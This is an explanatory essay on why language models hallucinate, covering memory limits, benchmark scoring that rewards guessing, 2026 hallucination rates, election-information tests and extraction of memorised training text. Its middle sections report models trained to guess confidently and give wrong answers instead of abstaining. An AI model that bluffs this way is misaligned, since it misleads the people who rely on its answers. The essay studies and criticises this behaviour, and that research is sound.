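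$$\text{bits per fact} = \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. For a given level of error, the pair of distributions with the smallest divergence sets the minimum memory that any method needs, and some methods come arbitrarily close to that minimum.

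Suppose every fact gets a score of 0.95, and so does one non-fact in 100. The ratio inside the logarithm is 100, so the model needs $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, bits of memory per fact. If only one non-fact in 200 gets that score, it needs 7.6 bits. Each halving of the false-acceptance rate adds one bit per fact, and the memory needed for a rate of exactly zero grows without limit as the number of plausible claims grows.

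### Why false confidence is the cheapest error

An efficient model gives no non-fact a middling score that would make it easy to filter out. If some non-facts scored 0.4 and no facts did, that score would already identify them as false, and the model could lower their scores to zero with no extra memory and a smaller penalty. The only non-facts that should score above zero are those the model can't distinguish from facts, and these have to share the facts' score. Spreading the facts over several scores doesn't help, because the logarithmic penalty is very large for a fact with a low score.

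Guo and Li prove that the best arrangement is unique. All facts get one high score. A fraction $q$ of the non-facts get exactly the same score, and all the others get zero. If the model has $b$ bits of memory per fact, then:

$$q = 2^{-b}$$

No confidence threshold can remove these errors without also rejecting every fact, because the false claims have the same confidence score as the facts.

This depends on the penalty, and a different goal would favour a different kind of error. With 6.6 bits per fact, a system could drop half of its facts and spend 13.3 bits on each of the others, which would reduce false acceptances from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If it kept the facts that take the fewest bits to store, it could in principle reach 1 in 40,000, according to Guo and Li's formula for systems that simply accept or reject. A hospital might prefer this trade-off, since a pharmacist can look up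 a missing dose but may not notice a wrong one. The system would have to make the trade-off when it stores the facts, because adding a threshold to an efficient model afterwards cannot achieve the same result.

### The price of a birthday

A false-acceptance rate of 1% sounds low, but each birthday has 364 wrong dates. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model accepts at least one of them is $1 - 0.99^{364}$, or about 97%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 15 bits per fact:

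| Memory per fact | Wrong claims accepted | Chance of accepting at least one wrong date for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 25% | almost 100% |
| 6.6 bits | 1% | 97% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 30% |
| 15.1 bits | 0.003% | 1% |

Writing down a date takes only $\log_2 365$, or 8.5, of the fifteen bits. But a store that contained only dates would return one for anybody, including people it had no record of. The other 6.6 bits, a large part of the memory, let it recognise who is in the records and otherwise abstain, so that only one stranger in 100 gets an invented birthday.

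### Testing the theorem

Guo and Li first trained very small models to give high scores to 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, which served as facts, and low scores to all other strings. The models had between 0.58 and 2.18 parameters per fact. Most non-facts scored near zero, but a visible group scored as high as the facts. In the model with one parameter per fact, the memory implied by the score distributions was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for that level of error. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that capacity, a model with one parameter per fact that accepted every fact would also accept about a quarter of all non-facts, even if it used its memory with perfect efficiency.

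When training put more weight on recognising facts, recall improved but the false acceptance rate rose sharply. Guo and Li therefore recommend putting more emphasis on rejecting non-facts. The results matched the theorem less closely when training put little weight on the facts, because the scores for facts and non-facts spread out instead of gathering at two points.

They then kept the original parameters of Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, fixed and trained a small number of added ones on 10,000 facts. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and the ISBNs of real books in others, mixed with false ISBNs that had real prefixes and valid check digits. The memory use implied by the scores was 14–22% above the minimum in both cases. Pretraining made learning faster but gave no measurable advantage in the final trade-off, even on real ISBNs. One typical run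 stored 3.44 bits per ISBN, which would at best limit false acceptances to about 9%.

These are good tests of the theorem, but they differ from chatbot use in two ways. The models judged claims that the researchers gave them, whereas a chatbot also has to write the claims. The facts were also random or nearly random, while real facts often have some pattern. For example, a drug's dose tends to resemble the doses of related drugs. This reduces the memory needed but may make a wrong dose for an unusual drug more plausible.

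The theorem also assumes a closed world, in which every claim outside the training facts counts as false, though many such claims are true in reality. This assumption makes the task easier, because a model could avoid all errors by accepting what it was taught and rejecting everything else. Even in this easier setting, with perfect data and permission to abstain, a model with too little memory will still accept some falsehoods. Facts must also be rare among the plausible claims, but this condition is not very strict. The pattern persisted when facts made up 0.3%, 3% and 30% of the candidates, although the fit was somewhat worse at 30%. For birthdays, 1 in 365 candidate dates is correct, or about 0.3%.

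### Rules and facts in the same memory

The weakest assumption is that the memory budget is fixed and small. An 8-billion-parameter model could hold 28.8 billion bits, enough for 1.9 billion birthdays at 15 bits each, so it should have no trouble storing those of well-documented people. Guo and Li reply that only a small part of a model's capacity is available for arbitrary facts. Their fine-tuned Qwen model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter, about a tenth of what the small models stored.

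They also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented personal profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters was only around 40% accurate on people who appeared four times in training. At 2 bits per parameter, it had room for more than 1,200 bits per profile, which should be plenty for a short one. The model probably failed because training had not put the rare people into memory, rather than because it lacked total capacity. A later section explains how frequency affects this.

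General patterns take up some of the space. Grammar lowers the loss on nearly every sentence, while a stranger's birthday lowers it on one or two, so training tends to store grammar first. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, published in October, worked out what this competition costs. They divide the information that a model $W$ retains about its training set $S$ into three parts:

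$$I(W;S) = I(W;\Theta) + I(W;B \mid \Theta) + I(W;K \mid \tilde{Z})$$

The first part is information about the rules, $\Theta$. The second is information about standalone facts, $B$, that no rule supplies. The third is a record of which true statements happened to be in the training set, $K$, out of all the true statements, $\tilde{Z}$. In the paper's example, Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol. Together with a rule about fathers and mothers, these standalone facts imply that Carol is Alice's grandmother. Whether the training text mentioned that Carol is the grandmother belongs to the third part, and remembering this gives the model no further information about the family.

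Suppose a model retains at most $C$ bits in total and accepts all $n$ standalone facts. If the facts are again rare among the plausible claims, its false-acceptance rate $\beta$ has a minimum:

$$\beta \;\ge\; 2^{-(C - C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{gen}})/n}$$

$C_{\text{rule}}$ is the least memory the rules require. $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the least memory the model must have used for details of its training set, which Xu and colleagues calculate from the gap between its performance on training examples and on unseen ones. Suppose a model has 10 million bits of memory and a million facts to store, leaving $C_{\text{gen}}$ aside. If the rules need 4 million bits, 6 bits are left for each fact and the model must accept at least 1.6% of false claims. If the rules need 7 million bits, 3 bits are left for each fact and the minimum rises to 12.5%.

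Rules can also save memory, since a model that has learned the rule about grandmothers doesn't need to store each grandmother separately. But no rule gives Bob's name, so a model can get better at reasoning and still be unreliable on arbitrary facts, even when the gap between its training and test performance is small.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on artificial family-like networks with 24,704 standalone facts. They compared networks with 16, 256 and 6,400 rules, using the same number of training examples for each. Models generally accepted more false claims with 6,400 rules than with 16 or 256, and larger models, up to 18.4 million parameters, accepted fewer. Adding more examples of derived facts did not always reduce false claims, and small and medium-sized models generally needed a moderate share of these examples to keep false claims low.

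This agrees with the bound, but it does not prove that storing the rules left less memory for the facts. The acceptance threshold had to be low enough to accept every true fact, including the derived ones. A single badly learned derived fact, such as who someone's grandmother is, could lower the threshold and increase the number of false claims accepted, even if the model's memory for standalone facts was intact. The paper does not measure the three kinds of information directly, and it describes its evidence as qualitative.

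The bound also does not determine how a real model will divide its memory. Developers can influence the division, for example by fine-tuning on the facts that matter for a particular use, which Guo and Li expect to increase those facts' share of memory. Developers can also supply documents with the question, so that the facts no longer have to fit into the parameters.

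## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it never learned a fact or had no room to store it. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often teaches models to guess instead. Developers choose and tune their models by test scores, and most tests give no credit for admitting doubt.

### Right-or-wrong scoring

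Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right only once in 365 times, but over thousands of such questions, guessing earns some points and abstaining earns none.

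Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer. If the list of possible answers is finite and at least one of them must be correct, at least one has a probability above zero of being correct, and giving that answer is better than abstaining.

Two small OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. O4-mini ranks higher if only accuracy counts, although it made more than three times as many errors.

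Kalai and colleagues also checked how ten influential benchmarks, taken from four public leaderboards in mid-2025, score "I don't know". Nine give it essentially no credit, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs and scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty repair. The tenth, WildBench, uses a grading model to rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. A reply with a hallucination may well score higher than "I don't know" under these instructions.

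### A penalty for errors

Some school examinations discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining scores zero, the average score from answering is $p - L(1-p)$. This is above zero only when:

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The penalty is the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels. For the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues tested, the rule gives:

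| Penalty for an error, L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score from an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

In the earlier example, the model gives 50 mg a probability of 0.52 and 5 mg a probability of 0.48. If those are the real chances of each dose being correct, the model should answer "50 mg" when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, that answer still earns 0.04 points on average. With a penalty of 9, it loses 3.8 points on average, so the model should abstain.

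The right penalty depends on the use. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, but an overstated weight limit for a lift could kill people. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, without putting numbers on the differences. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For a penalty of $L$, an equivalent rule gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an error and $L/(1+L)$ points for abstaining, so a penalty of 3 becomes 75% credit for "I don't know". Stating either rule gives the model information about the stakes that ordinary test questions leave out.

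### Testing stated penalties

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scores would favour or discourage a simple method of reducing hallucination. They used the SimpleQA questions and four leading models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The method kept the first answer if they did and replaced it with "I don't know" if they didn't.

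They ran the test with the ordinary questions and again with the scoring rule added to each question. Each pair in the table gives the average score without the consistency check, followed by the score with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
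| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The score with no penalty is accuracy, and subtracting the penalty-1 score from accuracy gives the error rate. When the rule was unstated, the check cut Gemini's errors from 28% to 9% of questions and GPT-5's from 44% to 14%. The check also lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

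With the rule stated, the check improved every score, including accuracy. Abstaining has no benefit when wrong answers carry no penalty, so for accuracy the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The accuracy gain of one or two points therefore shows only that a second attempt helps slightly, and it required extra computation.

Stating the rule, without any check, raised Grok 4's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to make its best guess, so it had been withholding some correct answers. These models can evidently adjust how often they guess when told the stakes.

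The models do not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even with the rule stated, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they remained strongly overconfident. The check would not have solved this at the highest penalty. Rescoring Gemini's answers to the ordinary questions, with the check, gives about +0.3 at a penalty of 3 but about −0.2 at a penalty of 9, because it answers 61% of the questions correctly and 9% incorrectly, and each error cancels nine correct answers.

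Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so questions without one are a more realistic test. Benchmarks could apply a suitable penalty without stating it, to test whether a model recognises a serious question, but someone would have to put a number on each kind of harm. Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining also leaves no category for useful answers such as "I would guess 1837, but check".

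The experiment shows that accuracy scores count against a method that reduces errors. It does not show that any developer has rejected such a method for that reason, and developers do sometimes accept lower accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on accuracy. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's main measure of factual hallucination for the model was correct answers minus incorrect ones. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer is better than no penalty, but it still rewards a model for giving an answer that has a 51% chance of being right.

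### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, but reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward has a different effect. Suppose three answers have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of being correct, and the model gives them with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$. Its average reward is:

$$0.5\,q_1 + 0.3\,q_2 + 0.2\,q_3$$

This is highest when $q_1$ is 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, although that answer is wrong half the time. It also removes a warning sign, because a model that used to give three different answers on three attempts now gives the same one each time.

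Some loss of calibration to the training text is desirable, because a model can't otherwise replace invented birthdays with "I don't know". Users need a model's stated confidence to match its accuracy. Models in mid-2025 did badly by this measure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, most had a calibration error above 70%, with accuracy below 30%.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) also argue in *AA-Omniscience* that benchmarks that reward guessing reinforce overconfidence during post-training. The reward calculation and the negative scores at high penalties both fit this explanation, but neither measures how much of the overconfidence comes from benchmarks. Some may come from human ratings, which developers also use in training, because raters may prefer a confident reply.

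### Rewarding abstention in training

The penalty can serve as a training reward as well as a test score. In reinforcement learning, the grader would give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error, so the model's best policy is to follow the threshold rule. But reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so a model that never abstains needs examples of abstaining first.

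Examples that train a model to say "I don't know" have to match the gaps in that model's knowledge. Adding many instances of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough, because the fact that a writer didn't know a date doesn't show whether the model has learned it. A developer could instead ask the model each training question several times and use "I don't know" as the target answer wherever the model is usually wrong.

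A different reward trains the model to state its confidence, $q$, with every answer. The grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and then subtracts the squared difference between that result and $q$. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is:

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2$$

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its real chance $p$ of being right. With a 50% chance, stating 50% earns 0.25 points on average and stating 90% earns only 0.09. A hospital could then set its own confidence threshold, so users would not have to state the stakes, which they seldom do. Kalai and colleagues point out that relying on confidence figures alone has a weakness, because a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. They prefer to withhold low-confidence answers in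 many uses, since some people disregard the warnings.

Kalai and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini with an instruction always to guess, which gives a rough measure of what it loses and gains by abstaining. Guessing raised its correct answers by 5.8 percentage points, from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its errors by 55.9 points, from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right, so abstaining was worthwhile whenever an error did more than about a tenth as much harm as a correct answer did good. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini, at 21.8% against 20.2%. It therefore scored lower on the ordinary test because it abstained more often, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly. However, the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one training reward.

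A later model can also abstain less often than its predecessor. Anthropic reports this for Claude Mythos 5.1 in its system card, the technical document published with the model. On factual questions answered without outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones. The net score is slightly lower with a penalty of 1 for each incorrect answer, and would be clearly lower with a penalty of 3 or 9.

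### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The most useful public comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark by Jackson, Keating and colleagues. It covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, with no penalty for abstaining. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

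$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate's denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a correct one. A very knowledgeable model can therefore do badly on it.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, with 79%, and on net score, with 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions it failed to get right that it answered wrongly, which is 12% out of 21%, or about 57%. A model that got 40% right, got 12% wrong and declined the other 48% would give just as many wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would be only 20%.

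Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Next is LFM3-1.7B, at 8%, whose name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters. Such a small model cannot hold many facts, so its low rate must come largely from declining to answer. OpenAI has made the same point with the example that a model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to judge whether its answer is reliable. For a hospital choosing a model, the share of attempted answers that are wrong is probably more useful than the hallucination rate. That share is about 13% for Claude Fable 5.2.

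These figures are much better than those from the spring. Live in the Future reported that in April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on the benchmark, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, three times the share for Claude Fable 5.2. The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed at about that time was 17%. The benchmark has since dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version, so the comparison understates the improvement.

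Longer reasoning explains little of the difference in wrong answers, at least within one model. Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5.2 at three reasoning settings. From the lowest of these to the highest, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, while the implied share of wrong answers stayed at 12–13%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less when it reasons, but o4-mini, which also reasons before answering, got three quarters of the SimpleQA questions wrong. Reasoning helps with answers a model can work out, such as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but it can't produce a birthday the model never learned. Whether the model then guesses or abstains seems to depend more on what its training rewarded.

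Developers' own figures are harder to compare because they count different things. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, about 0.8% of claims were incorrect but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error, according to Aigazine. Both figures can be right because a response contains several claims. Some system cards also omit basic facts about their tests. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives almost no details of its internal hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of questions.

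Scores on factual quizzes also don't show how well a chatbot will answer when people need current information. Before the US midterm elections, a nonprofit group had seven chatbots and AI search tools tested on common voter questions, phrased exactly as Google's autocomplete suggests them. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the fault could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

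By the threshold rule, a typical Claude answer to these questions would not be worth giving at a penalty of 3, and a typical ChatGPT answer would only break even at a penalty of 9. A high penalty seems reasonable, because missing a registration deadline can prevent someone from voting, while a referral to the election office takes a few minutes. But guessing from memory is only one possible cause of the errors. These tools cite web pages, and a page with last year's deadline would produce the same mistake.

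McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers from that interface with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

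The same test also showed a drawback of models not answering, which affected Spanish speakers more. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers asked some questions in both Spanish and English. Refusals, errors and blanks made up 32% of the replies on voting in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

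## Repeated passages and rare cases: how frequency decides what is learned

How often a fact appears in the training text largely determines whether a model can recall it or has to guess. A model may reproduce a passage word for word if the training text contained many copies of it, yet retain nothing usable about a disease described in only a handful of case reports. Reproduced text can expose a patient's records, and missing knowledge can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

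### Testing for text reproduced word for word

Researchers usually test for word-for-word memorisation by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and letting it continue by greedy decoding. They count a success if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that this test misses a good deal of memorisation. Greedy decoding gives only one continuation, which fails if a single comma is changed. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the greedy continuation from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model differs slightly from the book. With ordinary sampling, the same model writes the exact text about one time in seven, and the exact text or a near copy, with at most five token edits, at least 71% of the time.

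A model can also produce text it never saw, so a match can wrongly suggest memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, give the extreme case of a prompt that says "Repeat after me" followed by the text, which works equally well on any text. They also tried a published method that counts a quotation as memorised if some prompt shorter than the quotation makes the model write it. The method worked on a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked just as well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

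Their remedy is to run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. A passage counts as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than unseen passages reach. For a passage $s$ and $N$ unseen passages, they calculate:

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

If four of 5,000 unseen passages score at least $s$, the result is 5/5,001, or 0.1%. Someone who claims memorisation only when the result is 0.1% or below will wrongly claim it for at most one unseen passage in a thousand, provided the two sets of passages are alike.

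They applied this comparison to OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters and public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles written before the model's training data ends and 5,000 from later articles. When the model had to match only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.5% of the training passages but also about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text. When it had to match 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one later passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data. The 50-token test therefore produces few false positives, but studies that rely on short matches can overstate memorisation considerably.

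Failing the test is much weaker evidence that a text is absent from the model. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to compare *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author. After they removed quotations from older works, no passage in the later novel had a probability above about $10^{-21}$, while passages above that level covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Sampling a passage at that level would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word. *Killer Instinct*, another novel from the same training collection, showed almost no memorisation, so a book's presence in the training data does not guarantee that the model memorises it.

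### What size and repetition add

Larger models reproduce more of their training text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted the passages of *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 2 models would write, exactly or nearly, at least once in a thousand attempts. They found 240 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 535 for the one with 13 billion and 4,324 for the one with 70 billion. The largest model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and would reproduce eighteen times as many passages, nearly two-fifths of those tested.

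In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) found that language models recalled frequent sequences more easily than rare ones, whether or not they were trained with extra pressure to memorise. Larger models responded more strongly to that pressure. As the pressure increased, accuracy on questions inserted into the training data rose about twice as steeply in a 27-billion-parameter model as in an 82-million-parameter one.

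How well a model memorises a passage depends on how often the passage appears relative to the size of the training set. *Hubble* (2025) tested this with a set of open models built to study memorisation, inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models memorised a password better when it appeared once in the smaller set than when it appeared once in the larger one. They could also forget inserted text if it did not appear again later in training. The paper therefore advises developers who cannot remove sensitive text to place it early in training and use a larger training set.

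Models nevertheless memorise some passages that appear only a few times in training. Researchers call reproducing a text "recitation" if it appeared more than five times in training, and "recollection" if it appeared five times or fewer. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, asked why recited text needs so many copies. They studied the Pythia models, whose developers published their training data and many intermediate versions. For each passage, they calculated the direction of parameter change that would make the passage more probable, and compared it with the direction in which training on other text moved the parameters.

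For recited passages, the two directions partly opposed each other. Other training text kept undoing what the model had learned, and further copies of the passage kept restoring it. For recollected passages, the directions were on average almost unrelated, so other text undid little and the passages did not need repeating. But Eichin and colleagues chose these passages because the finished model had memorised them, so the result explains why the model retained them and does not imply that it would retain a typical rare passage. They studied only 32 passages of each kind and simulated the training updates.

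They also retested passages that earlier researchers had listed as memorised, using 32 tokens for the prompt and 32 for the match, and between 10% and 20% failed. They attributed the failures to small numerical differences in hardware and software, which can change one token and so break an exact match.

### Patient records and classified files

Fine-tuning a model on patient records creates conditions that favour memorisation. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) describes tuning a Llama 2 model on about 3,000 reports of harm from medicines, averaging 36 tokens each. One report is about a three-thousandth of that collection, whereas the same 36 tokens would be about one part in 400 billion of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text. The *Hubble* result comes from far larger collections and gives no exact rate for one this small, but it suggests that memorisation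 would be much stronger. A collection this small also leaves the model with plenty of spare capacity, as an earlier section explained.

A hospital that checked each record with one greedy continuation could miss a serious leak. If a model writes a record once in a thousand attempts, the chance of it appearing at least once in $n$ attempts is $1 - 0.999^n$, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 attempts. A busy hospital chatbot could receive that many questions in a day, although few would contain the right prompt. The hospital could instead calculate each record's probability, which takes a single pass through the model, and compare it with the probabilities of records left out of the tuning data. It could also compare the tuned model with its untuned version, which helps separate what tuning added from what the model could already predict. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025)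 makes this second comparison for real patient records.

Tuning a model on classified documents makes access rules harder to enforce. A filing system can check a reader's clearance for each document, but tuning mixes all the documents into shared parameters, so anyone who can question the model might be able to extract part of any of them. An agency should therefore classify the tuned model at the level of the most highly classified document in its tuning data.

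Measures against copying can also suppress correct rare facts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits copying by keeping a large model's predictions close to those of a much smaller one. Loosening this limit made generated biographies more accurate. Accuracy rose quickly for well-known people but slowly for obscure ones, for whom it also levelled off much lower. The small model had learned few facts about anyone, and even the large one was unreliable about obscure people.

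### Frequency times importance

Obscure people and rare diseases compete with common subjects for space in a model. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out the result of this competition exactly for a simplified learner. It has to learn a mixture of tasks, each of which depends on several patterns, or features. If task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the training data, and its feature $j$ has importance $\lambda_{k,j}$, the utility of that feature is:

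$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \, \lambda_{k,j}$$

Importance here means how much prediction error the feature removes from its own task. Leaving the feature out raises the average loss by exactly its utility. A model with room for $N$ features therefore minimises its loss by keeping the $N$ features with the highest utilities.

Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and its features have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, following the rule $1/j^2$. A rare task makes up the other 1% and has one feature, with an importance of 1. The ranking is:

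| Rank | Feature | Frequency × importance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, 1st | 0.99 × 1 | 0.990 |
| 2 | Common task, 2nd | 0.99 × 1/4 | 0.248 |
| 3 | Common task, 3rd | 0.99 × 1/9 | 0.110 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | Common task, 9th | 0.99 × 1/81 | 0.0122 |
| 10 | Rare task | 0.01 × 1 | 0.0100 |
| 11 | Common task, 10th | 0.99 × 1/100 | 0.0099 |

A model with room for nine features never keeps the rare one, so it learns nothing about the rare task. Its average score still looks good because it captures 93% of what there is to learn in the mixture. More data in the same proportions would not help, because the ranking depends on each task's share of the data, not on the number of examples.

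The rarer the task, the more room the model needs to learn it. If the task made up 0.01% of the data instead of 1%, its feature would rank hundredth, and the model would need ten times as much room to keep it. If the task made up 3%, its feature would rank sixth, and the nine-feature model would learn it.

The formula does not include the harm an error causes people. A fatal drug interaction and a minor point of football history have the same utility if they are equally frequent and learning them reduces prediction error equally. A developer who wants the model to learn the interaction first has to change the data or the penalty.

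### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes the best model of a given size, and training approaches that model through updates that compete for the same parameters. In the nine-feature model, a batch containing the rare task moves some parameters towards it, but the common task uses those parameters for its ninth feature, which has a higher utility than the rare one. The next batches consist almost entirely of common examples and move the parameters back, so the model has to start learning the rare task again when it returns. In a model with room for ten features, the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.0099, so the rare feature, at 0.0100, can replace it and stay.

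Size also helps because common tasks stop moving the parameters once the model has mastered them. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the combined update $G$ from the common tasks:

$$\|G\| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\mu_1 \, \delta}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the highest utility among the common features, and $\delta$ is the part of the common tasks the model does not yet capture. In the example, a model that used nine features for the common task would leave a $\delta$ of about 0.104, and one that used 99 would leave about 0.010, which lowers the limit on disruptive updates by about two-thirds.

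In one experiment, researchers withheld a rare task for a long stretch (1,280 training steps in one run), then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Small models learned the task briefly after each of these batches but forgot nearly all of it before the next one. Large models retained part of what they had learned each time and added to it.

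### From a toy learner to language models

Huang and colleagues then pretrained OLMo language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. To control how often a task appeared, they invented two that ordinary text does not contain. They gave each of 100 words a secret number from 0 to 99. One task was to compare the numbers of two words. In the item "address analyze pony", for instance, "pony" means that the number for "address" is smaller than the number for "analyze". The other task was to add the two numbers, starting again from 0 after 99. They kept half of each task's 10,000 possible items for testing and inserted the rest into the training data at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. A batch in the comparison runs held about 4 million tokens.

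The larger models learned much rarer tasks than the smaller ones did. They also answered items that were not in their training data, so they had learned the rule and not only the examples. Addition was harder, and only larger models whose training data included it fairly often could do new sums. When the researchers inserted the same number of comparison items in widely spaced bunches, the models learned the task less well.

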